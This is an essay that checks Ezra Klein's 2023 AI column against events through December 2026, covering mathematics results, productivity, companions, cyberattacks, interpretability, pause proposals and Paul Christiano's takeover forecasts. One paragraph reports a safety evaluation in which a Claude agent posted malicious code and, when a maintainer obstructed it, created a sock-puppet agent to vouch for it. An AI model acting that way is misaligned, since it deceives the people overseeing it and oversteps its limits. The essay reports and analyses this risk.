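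On 9 October, Klein interviewed Narayanan. The description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) includes the question of whether AI is an "alien mind", a new species or something more normal, and refers to the essay on normal technology as extremely influential. But in his next column, nine days later, Klein described a loss of control without precedent in earlier technologies.

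In "Would You Press This Button?", published on 18 October, Klein imagined a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, something else would move so far ahead of people that they would barely understand their world and could never take back control. In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, a reply to Klein, the law and psychology scholar Fondacaro (2026) describes Klein's answer as a troubled maybe-not. Klein's most vivid example was his father, a mathematician who had seen OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Drawing on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, Klein argued that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

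He called the process "gradual disempowerment", a term Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people role by role, institutions lose that reason to look after them, and competitors displace anyone who refuses to hand work over to AI. People could permanently lose control this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

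In this account, as in 2023, competition drives the danger and Klein worries about what people cannot understand. In 2023 he meant how the models work, and by 2026 he also meant the knowledge they produce. The danger itself changed more, from programmers calling up something that might be a demon in the 2023 column to people giving up control through a series of individually rational decisions in the button column. The new argument applies even if the technology delivers everything its makers promise, in which case the survey's question about extinction would not arise.

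Fondacaro objects that Klein looks for control in the wrong place, since most people already depend on machines they don't understand, and society governs M.R.I. scanners through regulation, licensing and liability. Klein had anticipated this objection and replied that knowledge of such machines had until now remained "a fundamentally human story". Klein's argument is stronger, because the institutions that govern scanners can call on people who understand the machines.

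Fondacaro's evidence from the board game Go is more persuasive. A 2023 study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players found that their decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived, so people can learn from a machine that has overtaken them. But learning from a machine does not give people power over it. Fondacaro relies on institutions to provide that power and wants them to give people a real voice in how AI is used. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions will have less reason to listen to people whose work they no longer need.

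## How the column's expectations compare with events to December 2026

The table compares the column's checkable claims with events up to early December 2026. Klein raised the effects in the last five rows only as questions, so the verdicts there show whether each effect has appeared.

| Claim in the column | Horizon | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can no longer picture the world 10 or 20 years out | 2033 to 2043 | Too early to judge | Not yet due |
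| Coming systems will make those of early 2023 look like toys | None given | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and writes most of Anthropic's code | Borne out |
| The step from large impact to unrecognizable world takes years, perhaps months | A duration with no starting date | US productivity is growing at its usual rate | Not yet due |
| What is coming will be weirder than the usual lists | None given | AI astonished mathematicians, while other surprises had been predicted | Partly |
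| AI has a hold on the present that crypto lacked | Already true in 2023 | More than a billion users and rapidly growing revenue | Borne out |
| It is unclear whether people can ever understand the systems | None given | Researchers can interpret many single neurons but not a whole model | Partly |
| A new era of science? | None given | Clear in mathematics, less so elsewhere | Partly |
| AI companions? | None given | Widely used, especially by teenagers | Borne out |
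| Millions out of work? | None given | Total hours worked rose slightly | Not borne out |
| Crippling cyberattacks? | None given | More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds | Partly |
| Help with biological weapons? | None given | Several developers could not rule it out | Partly |

### The toys forecast

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025.

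On 6 October OpenAI released a model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. But OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and it made no progress on more than nine in ten of them.

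Programming changed as much. Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development. Both figures come from a company about to sell shares, and the second depends on what counts as leading. Even if the figures are inflated, no model of early 2023 could have done anything close to this much of the work, so Klein's forecast about toys has come true.

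His forecast that the future would be "weirder" than the usual lists is harder to judge. *This Changes Everything* (2023) borrows the historian Erik Davis's definition of weird things as those that "deviate from the norms of informed expectation". The mathematics fits that definition, since Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction".

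During a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. When a human maintainer got in the way, it set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). This would have seemed bizarre to most Times readers in 2023, but AI safety researchers had been warning for years that capable systems might deceive people who obstructed them.

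### Little sign of it in the economy

Output per hour in American businesses rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau had earlier put average annual growth in the current business cycle at 2.2 percent, so growth that year was close to average. At that year's rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years.

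Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it converts a single quarter's growth to an annual rate. Such figures fluctuate, and no boom followed the equivalent figure of 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to measured output, and even a huge increase in the code written at one company barely changes it, because most of the economy is other work. The figures fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects spread slowly and Klein's fear that AI would outrun slow institutions. But they are evidence against reading the column, in 2023, as a forecast that everything would change within three or four years.

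### When did the large impact begin?

Christiano expected AI to take years, or possibly months, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it, so any judgment of his forecast depends on when the large impact began.

If the change Christiano described began in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had a mass audience, then 45 months have passed and the world is still recognizable. The change did not happen within months, which he thought possible but never called the most likely outcome. If "years" means less than ten, his main claim could still come true before March 2033.

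If the interval began in June 2026, at the start of the six months that djbinder counted, it is only half a year old. A transformation within months is still possible, and the main claim stays open until 2036. Someone who judges impact by productivity could even argue that the interval has not begun. No choice of start date refutes the claim, so the lack of a refutation does not confirm it. Klein would have helped his readers by asking Christiano what he meant by a large impact.

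Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

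He also put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, they imply a roughly 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over before the year was out.

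In 2022 Christiano put the chance of a runaway acceleration of technology by 2030 at about 15 percent, so he has become far more alarmed. A takeover by November 2029 would also confirm the column's claim, since it would come less than seven years after the earlier starting date and about three years after the later one. But his new warning is another forecast by the same person, so it isn't evidence for the old one. He has just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which makes him better informed than most forecasters and gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

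### The list of possible effects

Klein asked whether AI might bring a new era of scientific progress, and gave DeepMind's protein predictions as an example. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. In mathematics, the new era has begun. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he had no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

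AI companions have become common. Common Sense Media, an American organization that studies children and technology, found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72 percent of the teenagers it surveyed had tried one, and about half used one regularly. Many were probably curious, and few people have given up human relationships for a chatbot, as the woman in Klein's example did. But the harm to some users may be serious. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

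Mass unemployment has not arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) shows that hours worked in American businesses rose 0.2 percent over that year, while output rose 2.5 percent. Output grows faster than hours in most years. These businesses employ roughly 130 million people, so a net loss of two million jobs would have cut hours by about 1.5 percent. Many people could still have lost a job to AI and found another, perhaps a worse one, with little effect on total hours.

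The rise in cyberattacks is better documented. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Klein had asked about "crippling" attacks, whereas the agency describes a large increase in ordinary crime, which can still do great damage to an organization with poor defences.

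There is no such record of incidents for biological weapons, and the best evidence is what developers find when they test their own models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment backed by some 30 governments, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Klein's later doubt that the systems of 2023 would be of real help was reasonable then, but it would be much harder to defend for the models of 2026. However, being unable to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill.

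### Whether AI was the next crypto

Klein answered the comparison with cryptocurrency by saying that AI already had a place in the present. Later usage supports this. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Customers pay to use the product, whereas most people who bought crypto hoped to sell it for more.

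He also asked whether AI was becoming "a money suck for investors", and his answer, "I don't think so", looks less secure. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, some 13 times its annual revenue at the current rate. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) covered the fall.

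Share prices are a poor test of Klein's claim. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, but the railways still changed the country. A crash could slow AI by making computing harder to finance, but AI is already widely used, and people would still have uses for it.

### Can people understand the systems?

When Klein doubted that anyone could ever understand the models, many researchers would have agreed that even a single neuron was hard to interpret. A neuron here is a small unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs a number. The standard view was that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so its activity reveals little about what the model is doing.

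In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this is mostly wrong. When Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) supports the related point that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

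If this holds for larger models, a researcher could replace part of O'Gieblyn's printout of billions of operations with a list of labelled neurons. That would be progress, and it would support Bill Benzon's 2023 objection to treating the models as permanently mysterious. But a model's answer comes from very many neurons acting together over many steps, and a list of what each one does doesn't explain how they combine.

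No one can yet use such knowledge to guarantee how a stronger model will behave. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Klein's statement that "we do not understand these systems" is therefore still mostly right, but his suggestion that people might never understand them looks weaker than it did.

### From the pause letter to the calls of 2026

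In a letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no such pause followed. In May, four months before the proposed pause would have ended, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, which it later presented as a rival to GPT-4. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognized the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI but did not limit AI development.

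The subject received far more public attention when it came up again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger backed him and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

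Two months later Christiano called on the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of fixed length, but Christiano's would last until the laboratories can protect their trained models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and an American company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. Klein described the same race, but Christiano treats it as something better security could ease.

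The European Union has come closest to the collective, enforceable decision to slow AI that Klein asked for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Twenty-seven countries back these powers, and companies can't ignore them. But the powers only enforce safety rules, and a company that complies may develop AI as fast as it likes. The Commission also can't stop anyone from training a model in California, even if it keeps that model out of Europe.

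In the United States, the proposals remain bills. They include Sanders's ban and a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating, which would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Such a rule might stop a single dangerous release but would do little to slow the general pace of AI development.

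OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its makers intend. The decision counts against the fatalism Klein attacked, since a company in the race held back a product. But it did not bind other companies, OpenAI could have reversed it at any time, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

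By December 2026, no government or group of companies had made the decision Klein asked for. His other option was for society to adapt faster. Europe's regulatory powers are a fair example of such adaptation, but they took effect almost three and a half years after the column appeared, when the models its readers knew were long out of date.
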